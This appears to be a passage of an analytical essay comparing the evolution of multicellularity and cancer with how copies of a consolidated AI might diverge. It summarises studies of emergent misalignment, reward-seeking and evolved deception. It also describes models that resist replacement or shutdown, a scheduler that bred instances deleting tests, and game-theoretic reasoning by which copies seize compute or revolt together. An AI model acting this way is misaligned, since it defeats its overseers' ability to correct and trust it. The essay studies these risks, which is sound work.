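After three mutations, a cell that leaves does worse than one that stays, even in conditions that used to favour leaving. Each mutation reduces the gain from leaving by 0.036, mostly by harming lone cells. Without that harm, leaving would still bring a gain of 0.082 after three mutations, and it would take 17 mutations to remove the gain. A benefit of 0.03 is about the average mutation size in the model.

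In the simulations, groups that had spent longer in favourable conditions accumulated more of these mutations, and lone cells took longer to replace those groups when conditions changed. In a more extreme version, lone cells sometimes failed to take over within the 300 rounds simulated. But ratcheting takes time, and when the initial gain from leaving was 0.5 instead of 0.1, it made no visible difference over the period studied. A young group whose cells would do much better alone is therefore the easiest to break up.

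A group can also become harder to leave because fewer mutations lead back to single life, for example after its cells lose a gene they would need to live alone. Natural selection can favour this change directly. While conditions favour groups, offspring that switch to living alone are at a disadvantage, so cells whose offspring rarely switch leave more descendants. In the simulations, the probability of switching fell from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 1,000.

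The two processes reinforce each other. Suppose the environment changes every ten generations and each kind of cell is at a disadvantage of 0.1 when conditions favour the other. The lineage then grows fastest if its cells switch kinds with a probability of about 0.2. But if ratcheting cuts the group cells' disadvantage to 0.07, the best probability drops below one in a million. A small asymmetry could almost stop a lineage from producing lone cells, even though the environment still favours them half the time.

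Ratcheting has less support from experiments than from theory. The best candidate for a real ratcheting trait comes from the yeast experiments, in which clusters repeatedly evolved higher rates of programmed cell death. Some cell deaths may help a large cluster by splitting it into smaller ones that grow faster, but a lone cell that dies presumably gains nothing. Libby and colleagues call this example putative and say researchers still need to measure such traits by competing cells that have them against cells that don't, both in groups and alone. Researchers also don't know how common ratcheting mutations are.

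Some groups should not ratchet at all. *Dictyostelium* forms its many-celled body to reach new food, but it can use that food only by turning back into single amoebae, so a mutation that harmed the amoebae would harm the whole life cycle.

### When does a partner give up living alone?

Ratcheting explains how relatives that already live together might become inseparable. Nguyen and colleagues ask why unrelated partners would. A facultative partner can benefit from a host when it finds one and reproduce alone when it doesn't, which seems better than depending on a host, so it is unclear why it would give up the ability to reproduce alone.

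Their model follows a symbiont, an organism that lives in close association with a host. A symbiont is either free or attached. The number of hosts is fixed, hosts do not evolve, and a symbiont dies if its host does. The central assumption is that energy a symbiont spends on finding hosts is not available for reproduction. The model also assumes that an attached symbiont reproduces at the same rate as a free one, plus a bonus from the host.

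A new variant spreads if, on average, each of its members replaces itself with more than one. The model writes this as

[ρ + βHτ / (ν − σ)] / (βH + μ) > 1.

The first term in the numerator, ρ, is the rate at which a free symbiont reproduces without a host. The second is its reproduction through hosts. It finds free hosts at the rate βH, where H is the number available, and while attached it produces free offspring at the rate τ. Attached symbionts die at the rate ν but reproduce along with their hosts at the rate σ, so the expected duration of an association is 1/(ν − σ). The denominator is the rate at which symbionts leave the free state, either by finding a host or by dying at the rate μ.

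The ratio τ/(ν − σ) is therefore the average number of free offspring that a symbiont produces from one association. If τ is 6, ν is 3 and σ is 0, the ratio is two. If the ratio is below one, a symbiont that enters a host does not replace itself on average.

Without a trade-off between reproducing with a host and reproducing alone, selection would favour symbionts that did as much of both as possible, so they would always stay facultative. With a trade-off, a symbiont gives up independent reproduction when finding hosts greatly reduces its reproduction and living with a host brings a large enough benefit. Even if finding hosts greatly reduces reproduction, a variant that puts more into living alone can invade when attached symbionts reproduce too slowly.

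A complete return to free living is also difficult. In the model, it happens when an association yields too few offspring to be worthwhile, or when hosts are extremely scarce. Between these extremes, partners usually evolve to keep some ability to live alone, so Nguyen and colleagues expect facultative symbiosis to be the norm.

Real microbes fit this only partly. The anthrax bacterium makes tough spores that help it reach new hosts, and it cannot reproduce outside them. The cholera bacterium reaches its hosts without making spores and can reproduce in the environment. *Campylobacter jejuni* also makes no spores, but it seems unable to reproduce outside a host. It might gain enough from its hosts to make up for this, or it might give up something else to reach them. Nobody has measured these trade-offs well enough to tell.

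This model and the ratcheting model seem to disagree about how easily parts become dependent because they describe different ways of life. Nguyen and colleagues study symbionts that pass through the outside world on their way to new hosts, so selection keeps acting on how well they live there. The ratchet works best in a lineage that stays in groups for a long time, because selection then does little to preserve the abilities that lone cells need. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that a symbiont inherited only through its host may become obligate without ever passing through a facultative stage. Together, the models suggest that parts that regularly spend time outside the whole are the most likely to remain able to leave it.

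### A case of actual reversal

Some cyanobacteria, which are photosynthetic bacteria, live as single cells, while others form chains called filaments. In *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, Schirrmeister, Antonelli and Bagheri (2011) built a family tree by comparing one gene across 1,254 cyanobacteria. They chose 58 to represent the main branches, about half of them single-celled, and used 10,000 possible versions of the tree to work out which ancestors were multicellular.

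Schirrmeister and colleagues concluded that multicellularity evolved early in cyanobacteria and that most of today's single-celled species descend from multicellular ancestors. Lineages returned to single-celled life at least five times, and at least one of them, *Spirulina*, later became multicellular again. The researchers concluded that repeated changes in both directions are possible. They therefore rejected Dollo's law for cyanobacteria, the view of some biologists that evolution cannot restore a complex trait once a lineage has lost it.

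The number of reversals is less certain than the fact that they happened. For the three early ancestors that matter most, the main method gave a 0.79 to 1.00 probability of being multicellular, depending on the assumed rates at which lineages gain and lose the trait. Three of the reversals lie in one large branch of the tree, which scored 0.99 on one measure of confidence but less than 50% on a stricter one. At least one more reversal probably happened elsewhere, but exactly where is unclear. The tree is based on a single gene, so data from more genes could change the count.

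The three reversals with known positions fit the idea of a ratchet. The multicellular members of that branch form simple filaments without specialised cells, so a cell that left would have had little to lose. In other cyanobacteria, some cells photosynthesise and others capture nitrogen, because oxygen from photosynthesis destroys the enzyme that captures nitrogen. A nitrogen-capturing cell would be much worse off alone. But the study did not test whether specialised filaments revert less often, and a few events on one family tree could not settle that question.

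### A checklist for reversal

Six conditions make it more likely that a larger individual will break back up, and the same six can be checked for the copies and subagents of a consolidated AI. Two are necessary, because the parts can resume independent lives only if they are able to live alone and have somewhere to live. The other four affect how likely a breakup is and how quickly it happens.

| Condition | Support from biology |
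|---|---|
| Parts keep the ability to live alone | Well supported. *Dictyostelium* cells separate routinely, while mitochondria cannot survive outside the cell. |
| A place to live exists outside the whole | Well supported. Some partners that need each other in nature can live apart in a laboratory that supplies what they lack. |
| Parts differ in ways that they pass on | Well supported for reversals by natural selection, since small genetic changes can switch microbes between single and group life. Facultative groups can separate without any such difference. |
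| Leaving pays | Well supported in the short term by experiments with yeast, bacteria and algae. Claims about the long term rest mainly on models. |
| Restraints on the parts are weak | Weakly supported. Policing in insects limits cheating inside a colony, which is not the same as preventing a break-up. Libby and colleagues suggest that physical barriers can keep cells from leaving. |
| Few traits depend on the whole | Mainly models. The simple filaments of cyanobacteria and the yeast experiments are consistent with it. |

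Whether parts can leave a whole, and whether they would benefit from leaving, can change over time. Parts may stay at first only because conditions outside are poor, and lose the ability to live alone in the meantime. If conditions outside then improve, these parts can no longer leave, even though parts that had kept the ability would benefit from leaving.

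## Would copies of an AI differ in ways that selection could act on?

A tumour starts with one cell that differs from its neighbours and passes the difference on. Copies of a computer file normally don't differ, so it is not obvious how anything similar could start among copies of an AI.

Natural selection has three requirements, in a formulation that goes back to the biologist Richard Lewontin. The members of a population must vary, their successors must inherit some of that variation, and the variation must cause some members to leave more successors than others.

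Take the thousand instances that maintain a company's software, and suppose that 5% of them work from a note that the others lack. In each round, the scheduler starts w₁ new instances, on average, for every instance with the note and w₂ for every instance without it. A fraction h of the carriers' successors also get the note. While the note is rare, its share of the fleet is multiplied in each round by about

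h × w₁ / w₂.

If w₁ is 1.2, w₂ is 1 and every successor inherits the note, the note's share of instances rises from 5% to about 67% in 20 rounds. If only 80% of successors inherit it, the factor falls to 0.96 and the note slowly disappears, even though its carriers still do better than the others. If w₁ equals w₂, the note can spread only by chance. If every instance already has the note, there is no variation for selection to act on, however harmful the note is.

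### Could the weights mutate?

One reason to doubt that AIs could develop something like cancer is that computers copy data almost perfectly. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that institutions run by human-level AI could pursue the same goals for millions of years, partly because digital error correction could preserve a detailed description of those goals for as long as anyone wanted. The paper is not about cancer, but error correction would also keep a model's weights from mutating.

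The simplest way to correct errors in a model's weights is to keep several copies and use the majority value. Suppose three computers each store the same weight, and each has a one in a million chance of getting it wrong. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three are wrong. The chance that any particular pair is wrong is a millionth of a millionth, or one in a trillion. There are three possible pairs, so the chance of a wrong majority is about three in a trillion. With five copies, at least three would have to be wrong, and the chance falls to about one in 100 quadrillion, which is 300,000 times smaller.

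Error-correcting codes do the same job with much less storage. They add extra digits to a message, chosen so that a computer can use them to reconstruct damaged parts. For long messages, a modest proportion of extra digits can make the chance of error as small as one likes.

Computation is harder to protect because an error in one step can carry over into the next. This can be addressed by splitting the work into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common result. A longer computation has more chances to fail, but each added machine cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor, so the hardware only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of operations. Increasing a trillion operations a millionfold would take about 1.5 times as much hardware. Finnveden and colleagues add that ordinary hardware is already so reliable that few applications use these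 safeguards.

All of these calculations assume that errors are independent, so that a fault in one copy doesn't make faults in the others more likely. Suppose there is also a one in a billion chance of an event that corrupts all three copies in the same way. The chance of a wrong majority is then about one in a billion, over 300 times the earlier figure, and adding a hundred more copies exposed to the same event would not reduce it. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit at once. They recommend storing copies far apart, which protects against meteors and earthquakes but not against a flaw that was in the weights before anyone copied them.

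A flaw that every copy shares is a correlated failure, and selection can't act on it because the copies don't differ in that respect. Random copying errors, which start most tumours, would almost never persist in an AI that checked its copies against a trusted original.

Exact copying can also favour selection, because if someone changes the weights on purpose, error correction preserves the changed version as faithfully as it preserved the original. New variants of the weights would be rare, but h would be very close to 1 for any that arose.

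### Where copies do differ

Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, and developers often change the weights. The main sources of variation differ in how their effects pass to later copies.

| Source of variation | What differs | How later copies could inherit it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The words that a model happens to choose in one run | Only if something saves the output |
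| Context and memory | Notes, instructions and tools | New instances load the same files |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a small file of additions to them | Exactly, by copying the file |
| Distillation | The weights of a student model that learns from a teacher's outputs | Approximately, by imitation |
| Version differences | Weights, training data and design | Exactly within a version, partly between versions |

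Context is the easiest of these to change. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) cites Continual Harness, a system in which an agent revises its own instructions, subagents, skills and memory during one continuous run. In such a system, what an agent learns can shape its successors. Biological inheritance rarely works this way. A blacksmith's children, for example, do not inherit the muscle he built through work. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research lists the inheritance of acquired traits among the reasons AI could evolve faster than organisms, along with the ability to design improvements instead of waiting for them to arise by chance mutation. Inheritance through notes is unreliable, though. A new instance might ignore the notes, or a summary might omit something important, and either would lower h.

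Distillation can pass on traits that a developer cannot see in the training data. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud and colleagues had a teacher model that favoured owls write lists of numbers. A student model trained on these lists named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect largely vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. According to *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), hidden traits can also pass through the scores that a judge gives during training. How strongly this kind of training affects the student depends on details such as how the reward is calculated. In one set of runs, averaging the reward over the length of an answer instead of adding it up moved the student only a sixth as far from its original behaviour. So an AI made of closely related models may pass on hidden differences more easily than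 one formed by merging unrelated models, although the unrelated models would differ more to begin with.

Finnveden and colleagues accept that error correction alone doesn't rule out changes in an AI's values. An AI that pursues goals in a changing world has to keep learning, and new experiences might shift its values if those values are spread across many habits of thought, as human values seem to be. They suggest often resetting instances to a well-tested state, which would reduce h to zero for anything an instance had picked up in its context. They also suggest having AIs with slightly different backgrounds vote on decisions, which would remove random drift but not drift that pushed most of the voters the same way. As an extreme measure, an institution could stop all learning that might change its values. Each measure has drawbacks. Frequent resets, for example, make an instance poorly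 suited to a project that takes months.

The third requirement, unequal reproduction, depends on how the AI allocates its resources. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) argues that AI models already meet every condition for evolution, because developers copy them, they vary, and people reuse the variants that perform well. This argument fits the market for models, but it would apply inside one consolidated AI only if variants that performed better were given more instances or more computing time.

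### Four proposed routes to "thought cancer"

A more direct comparison with cancer is the conjectured "thought cancer" in swarms of robots that build other robots. It would begin when one robot abandons the swarm's goal unnoticed and then makes more robots like itself. The proposed causes are unfamiliar sensor readings, corrupted data, long-running processes and deliberate attacks.

Unfamiliar readings might lead a robot to reason in ways that nobody saw in testing. This would change its context but not the blueprint for new robots. Any robot it built would be normal unless the builder also handed over its memory or sent the same reasoning to others as messages. The reasoning of a robot that runs for a long time without a reset could also drift far from where it started, but a reset would erase the result unless the robot had saved it somewhere.

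Corruption of the blueprint is most like a mutation, because every robot built from the damaged blueprint would inherit the damage. It is also the kind of change that error correction is best at preventing. If the master copy were damaged before the checks began, every new robot would have the damage, and there would be no new healthy robots for the damaged ones to outcompete.

An attack is the most likely of the four causes to produce a change that robots pass on, because an attacker can design instructions to be saved and copied. But such an attack begins as an infection from outside rather than a failure from within.

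In all four cases, the changed robots would also have to build more robots than the normal ones do. A robot that is only confused will probably build fewer. According to the conjecture, some cancer of this kind is inevitable if the swarm lasts long enough. That would follow only if harmful changes kept getting past the resets and checks, and the conjecture includes no estimate of how often they would.

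### How far can a small change in training reach?

Most cancers need several mutations, but a little training can change a language model's behaviour well outside the subject of the training.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, published in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AIs should enslave humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The flawed code was the same in both cases, so something like a willingness to deceive users seems to have spread from the training examples to the model's other answers.

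Training can also improve behaviour broadly. OpenAI wrote realistic conversations in health, law, education and other fields. Each tests whether a model under pressure shows a good trait, such as honesty, openness to correction or concern for human welfare. In 2026, OpenAI added a small amount of this material to a model's reinforcement learning, a form of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. The model did better on over 80% of more than 50 tests than one trained with the same amount of computing but none of this material.

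Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated the experiment with models whose weights are public. They trained GPT-OSS-20B for 100 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts (51,200 attempts in total), adjusting only a small set of weights added to the model. It improved in fields not covered by the training and on general tests of alignment, and it better resisted prompts meant to give it a bad character. Two other models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien think that their training data may not have been good enough for those models and that newer models have less room to improve.

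If a consolidated AI fine-tuned forty copies of itself for forty different jobs, the copies could, on this evidence, end up differing in honesty as well as skill, without anyone intending it. Each could then pass on its character exactly. The experiments compare models that had different training, but none includes competition in which the more successful variants get more copies.

### Why do some traits spread during training?

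Reinforcement learning does involve something like competition. A model makes many attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever the high-scoring attempts have in common. A habit that appears in 5% of attempts and slightly raises the score can become more common in the model's behaviour, much as the note spread through the fleet.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, is an attempt to measure this process. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that describes the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team wants developers to be able to find and remove the pressure behind a bad trait, instead of treating the symptoms. They tested the framework on several models and training set-ups.

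It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a model trains in 100 environments instead of one. A trick that works in only one of them now gets about a hundredth of the practice, while working out what the grader rewards, and supplying it, can succeed in all 100. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety in training lets such reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start. The variety needed follows a power law, so it grows by roughly the same factor each time the initial probability of reward-seeking is halved.

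Evidence from real models is mixed. A team from Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader and some other authority, such as its users, wanted different things. Later versions sided with the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no such effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the first result, but it suggests that such training doesn't turn every model into a reward-seeker.

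Even when a trait does spread this way, it usually ends up in a single set of weights that all the copies share. This is closer to a mutation in an egg, which every cell in the body inherits, than to one in a lung cell. The copies would come to differ only if parts of the AI trained separately, for instance if each regional fleet kept learning from its own results.

### Breeding or natural selection?

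*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, April 2026) distinguishes two ways AI could evolve. In "breeder" scenarios, people decide which variants are good and control which ones reproduce. In "ecosystem" scenarios, variants spread by whatever means work. Biologists have run ecosystems of this kind inside computers for decades. In one, Tierra, small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and some evolve into parasites that exploit other programs. According to the paper, cheating and deception reliably appear in such systems, even very simple ones.

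They don't think breeding is safe either. Farmers have mostly selected animals for traits that don't affect whether people can control them, such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may make it harder to control. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will favour the variants that are best at escaping it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

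The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied in July 2026 in a letter to the same journal, *Domesticated, not feral*. His argument, given at greater length in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, depends on who sets the standard of success. Müller and colleagues had described the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents rewrite themselves and the better ones produce offspring, as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry answers that this is breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents are better. He also addresses the objection that thousands of separate users and companies now do the selecting, replying that dogs and crops also had thousands of breeders, who took them in many different directions. He adds that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming any harder to control.

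Boudry also disputes that deceptive text from language models is evidence of evolution. He thinks that models produce it because they continue stories in which deception makes sense. Showing that evolution was at work would require deceptive agents that outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness. He argues that deception currently hurts a model's prospects because developers retrain models that deceive.

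Müller and colleagues answered that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. A deceptive AI could also gain leverage over the people selecting it. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, responded that dog breeders knew nothing about genes either, but managed well enough by choosing the dogs they liked. He accepts that AI reproducing in the wild would be dangerous and supports a ban on releasing such AI.

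The strongest reply to Boudry's comparison with dogs is that a breeder can watch a dog for years, and a dog that bites does limited damage, while one undetected fault in a widely copied AI could do a great deal. Boudry has the better case about AI today, since none of the examples he discusses involves AI that reproduces in the wild without people choosing what survives. Rana and Singh want to replace the argument with measurements. They would check whether an AI system can start new instances, keep changes, generate variation, favour some variants and act on the outside world, and they would require developers to record each variant's ancestry.

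Inside a consolidated AI, the breeder would be the AI itself or its scheduler. Boudry's distinction gives some reason to think that the AI's copies would not develop a drive to survive at any cost. It gives much less reason to rule out cancer-like defection, because a breeder can favour a harmful variant by mistake. The scheduler that rewarded finished tasks, for example, bred instances that habitually deleted tests.

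*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a general form of this problem. In the model, an AI's success is the sum of its real usefulness and its skill at fooling its evaluators. Each AI designs its successors and can improve either trait without affecting the other, so evolution increases both. Replacing the evaluators' judgement with objective tests would remove the benefit of fooling people, but AIs could still find ways to pass the tests without doing the work.

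*Evolving Deception* (2026) comes close to the demonstration that Boudry asked for. Its agents bid for contracts and revised their own strategies between rounds. Deception arose consistently, even in agents not instructed to deceive. But deception gave agents an advantage in this simulated market, whereas Boudry argues that AI companies remove that advantage by retraining the models they catch. A consolidated AI would likewise have to catch and retrain its own deceptive copies.

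## Would copies of the same AI want the same things?

A tumour begins with a mutation, but two copies of an AI could come into conflict while still identical. Whether they do depends on what their goals refer to.

### Goals that refer to their holder

Some goals are about the world, such as curing a disease. An AI with that goal succeeds no matter who cures the disease. Other goals, such as "keep me running", refer to whoever holds them. Philosophers call words like "I", "here" and "now" indexical because what they refer to depends on who uses them, where and when, and goals can be indexical in the same way.

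Suppose two identical copies, A and B, have 100 hours on a computer that can run only one of them at a time. Each can share the computer or try to seize it. If both share, each gets 50 hours. If only one tries to seize it, that copy gets 90 hours, the other gets none, and the disruption wastes 10. If both try, each gets 30 and the disruption wastes 40.

If both copies want to cure a disease, only the total hours of work matter to them. The total is 100 hours if both share, 90 if one seizes and 60 if both seize, so both prefer sharing. If one copy had to stop for good, neither would mind which. But if each copy's goal is "keep me running", A cares only about its own hours. Seizing gets A 90 hours instead of 50 if B shares, and 30 instead of none if B seizes, so A does better by seizing whatever B does. The same is true of B, so in this prisoner's dilemma they end up with 30 hours each when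 they could have had 50.

The goal hasn't mutated, and error correction would confirm that its wording is the same in both copies. But identical wording gives copies the same interests only if it refers to the same thing in each copy. Cells in a new clone don't have this problem, because selection can favour a cell that helps others with the same genes.

Copies that share a goal about the world can still disagree. If two copies have worked on different treatments, each may think its own is more promising and want to use the computer they share for it. They could settle this by comparing evidence, since both want whichever treatment works. Such copies also have less reason to protect themselves. People usually expect an AI to resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it has stopped, but a copy can leave the work to another copy that shares its goal.

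Researchers disagree about which kind of goal training tends to produce. Training AIs against each other could reward each one for looking after itself. Alex Meinke, an AI safety researcher, finds this plausible but thinks current training mostly has the opposite effect. Models learn to hand parts of a task to subagents that are copies of themselves, and to continue long tasks after a summary has replaced their earlier context. Both could encourage a model to identify with other instances. Meinke also cites, as only mild evidence, a model that had learned to cheat for high scores and then wanted to sabotage research on preventing such cheating so that its future instances could get reward easily.

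### What would a mind want its copies to want?

In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, the researcher Carl Shulman (2010) suggests that even a selfish mind would want its copies to get along. He considers software models of human brains, which could copy themselves freely. Suppose such a mind cares only about its own future selves and is about to create two copies. If it cares equally about both, it would want each copy to care as much about the other as about itself.

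Suppose one copy could give up an hour of its own computing time to save another copy three hours. The original would want it to make this trade, because the pair would gain two hours overall. The copy will make it only if it gives the other's time more than a third of the weight it gives its own. If it gives both equal weight, it will always make the trade-offs the original would have chosen. The original therefore has a reason to change its own values before it makes the copies.

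The argument fails if the original doesn't care equally about its copies. An AI that starts a thousand subagents for an afternoon's work may care about the work but not about the subagents. It would want them to be loyal to the task or to itself, and they might have no reason to look after each other.

It also fails if the original does not see the copies as its future selves. Philosophers disagree about this even for humans. In a survey Shulman cites, more than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. An AI that identified only with its current process would be like the second group, and might have no wish to make its copies care about each other.

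Even an original that cares equally needs the power to shape its copies' values. In today's systems, an operator or scheduler usually starts new instances, whose values come from their training and instructions.

Equal care may also fade as copies gather different experiences. *Eigenism* (Hendrycks, 2026) proposes that a rational AI should care about others in proportion to how much of its own "pattern" (its memories, skills and character) they carry. In the simplest version, an entity's score is the share of the pattern it carries, with credit for each piece divided equally among everyone who carries it.

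Suppose A's pattern has 100 equal pieces and B carries all of them. Each copy scores 0.5, so A should care about B as much as about itself. If A then gains 100 new pieces that B lacks, A's score rises to (50 + 100)/200, or 0.75, and B's falls to 50/200, or 0.25. In a fleet of a thousand copies, the same amount of new experience would give A a score of about 0.5 and each other copy 0.0005, so A should care about itself about as much as about the other 999 combined. Hendrycks concludes that a subagent that drifts too far before rejoining the main AI may develop a rational incentive to resist deletion. This is a proposal about what an AI ought to care about. Hendrycks predicts that capable AIs will come to care in roughly this way, but the formula is untested.

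Shulman also expected drift, and suggested that copies might agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values changed. But even if copies kept caring equally about each other, that would not make them loyal to the rest of the AI, since two copies that look after each other could also conspire.

### What does a model mean by "I"?

In several experiments, researchers have changed what a model takes itself to be and then observed its choices. *The Artificial Self* (2026), by Raymond Douglas, Jan Kulveit and colleagues, considers six possible boundaries of a model's identity, according to *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026). A model might identify with its instance, its weights, its persona, its lineage, a collective, or the whole system of software and memory around it. Douglas and colleagues assigned identities through system prompts, the standing instructions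 a model reads before a conversation, and tested how this affected misaligned behaviour. They argue that changing the boundary can alter behaviour as much as changing the model's goals. They also showed that a fine-tuned persona can direct its own replication into fresh weights, which would let a persona outlast the model it began in.

Douglas and colleagues also asked models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, how much they would like to switch to each of several identities. One description contained deliberate contradictions, such as claims to both complete and incomplete self-knowledge, and scored far below the others. The researchers suggested that a coherent identity gives a model a simpler basis for predicting text. If so, models might tend to settle on coherent identities regardless of their instructions.

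A follow-up experiment makes this less certain. It added contradictions to six identities, assigned each version to five models as their own, and ran 4,200 trials. The models still rated coherent identities higher on average. But in 36 of 48 set-ups, a model assigned a contradictory identity gave that identity the highest average rating. GPT-4o and Grok 4.3 did this every time. More capable models did so less often, though Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes explained the contradictions away. The ratings therefore partly reflect a preference for whatever identity the prompt assigns. Two instances with the same weights but different prompts could identify with different things, and each might prefer to keep its own identity.

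Hao and Ho changed the boundary through fine-tuning instead. They trained five open models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of five identities. The dialogues stated what "I" refers to and when it ends, but expressed no preferences or intentions. Hao and Ho then asked the models to make choices in hypothetical situations. The table gives averages over the five models. Its second column shows how much more often the trained models refused a change that would end the thing they identified with.

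| What "I" refers to | Refuses to end it, compared with the original models | Calls an identical copy "me" | Accepts replacement by an identical copy | Accepts replacement by an unrelated model | Approves an unneeded copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Instance | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
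| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |

Models trained to identify with their instance behaved most like the two copies that fight over a computer. They almost never accepted replacement, even by an identical copy. Models with the other identities usually accepted it, which would make it easier for a consolidated AI to stop some copies and start others. But they also approved unneeded copies of themselves about three times as often as the original models did, and they more often refused changes to whatever they identified with. An identity that reduces rivalry between copies may therefore make the whole AI harder for people to correct.

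The trained models also tended to pass on their identity. When Hao and Ho let the models adjust a successor's training data, the models increased the share that taught their own identity in 67% to 88% of responses. The figure was 69% even for models that identified with their instance. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from Shulman's argument, because successors that each identified only with their own process would be potential rivals.

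Hao and Ho trained each version only once and recorded choices in imagined situations, so their results do not show that a model would act to protect or copy itself. Small changes in wording can also affect such choices. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that calling a model's replacement a "competitor" raised resistance by 5 percentage points. Calling it a "finetuned version" of the same model lowered resistance by 8.7 points in one model and 16.5 in another that reasons before it answers.

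### When does similarity lead to cooperation?

Even copies with self-referring goals might cooperate because they know how alike they are. If A and B run the same program on the same inputs, B will share the computer exactly when A does. A can therefore rule out the cases in which only one of them seizes it. If both share, A gets 50 hours; if both try to seize it, A gets 30. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called this kind of reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* extends it to civilisations that could never communicate.

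Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory treats A's choice as evidence about B's, so it recommends sharing. Causal decision theory considers only what A's choice causes, and A's choice does not cause B's, so it recommends seizing the computer even against an exact copy. The same disagreement arises in Newcomb's problem, where a reliable predictor has put a large prize in a closed box only if it predicted that the player would turn down a smaller prize beside it. According to *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026), David Lewis argued that a prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem for each player. José Luis Bermúdez objected that players in a prisoner's dilemma by definition know nothing about each other's choices. His objection seems weaker for two AIs that know they are copies.

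If the copies are only similar, A's best choice depends on what it expects B to do when they differ. Suppose B makes the same choice as A with probability p and otherwise makes the opposite one. Sharing gives A an average of 50p hours, and seizing gives 30p + 90(1 − p), so sharing is better when p is above about 82%. If B instead seizes the computer whenever it isn't matching A, sharing still gives 50p but seizing always gives 30, so sharing is better when p is above 60%. When p is 70%, A does better by seizing in the first case and by sharing in the second.

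Current language models differ in how they respond to similarity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) had nine models play a single round of a prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, completing the switch somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. GPT-4o chose roughly at random.

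In their written reasoning, the models mostly cited their own payoff and hardly ever the players' joint welfare. Their cooperation therefore depends on how similar they believe the players are, and those beliefs may be poorly founded. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random similarity scores.

This kind of cooperation is harder to sustain among many players. Kundu and colleagues prove a limit on how far a stable pattern of choices can fall short of the best joint choice. If every pair of players has similarity b, the shortfall for each of n players is at most 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the range of possible payoffs. When b = 0.99, this limit is 1% for two players but over 99.99% for a thousand, so the theorem then guarantees almost nothing, although the actual shortfall could be much smaller. In their experiments, too, models cooperated less when they had several partners. Exact copies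 would avoid the problem, but they would need the same instructions as well as the same weights, and instances in a working fleet usually have different instructions.

A model also doesn't always treat its own copies better than strangers. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a 20-round game in which each player received 10 points per round and could put some into a shared pot. They told some models, falsely, that the other player was the same model. This claim made GPT-4o contribute 2.3 fewer points per round when both players had instructions to value collective welfare, but 3.0 more when both had instructions to maximise their own score. After Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name, the increase shrank to about 0.1 points. In a later version with four real copies, the effect again varied by model and instructions.

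Copies that reason alike can also all defect. If they all reason causally, as GPT-5.4 mini apparently did, they will all try to seize the computer for the same reason. They could also revolt together against the AI as a whole. Suppose a revolt succeeds only if at least 500,000 of a million copies join it, and the AI shuts down any smaller group. A copy that treats its choice as independent of the others' expects to revolt alone, so it obeys. But if a copy expects each of the others to match its choice with a probability of 60%, it expects about 600,000 to join if it does. The reasoning that led A and B to share a computer would then favour revolt, provided that the copies would gain from it. They could do this without exchanging messages, but they would have to act at about the same time, which is difficult for instances working on different tasks.

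### Independent and shared failures

Suppose a million copies are running and each has a one in a million chance of defecting, independently of the rest. The chance that none defects is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%,

so the chance of at least one defector is about 63%. There would rarely be many. The chance of ten or more is about one in nine million.

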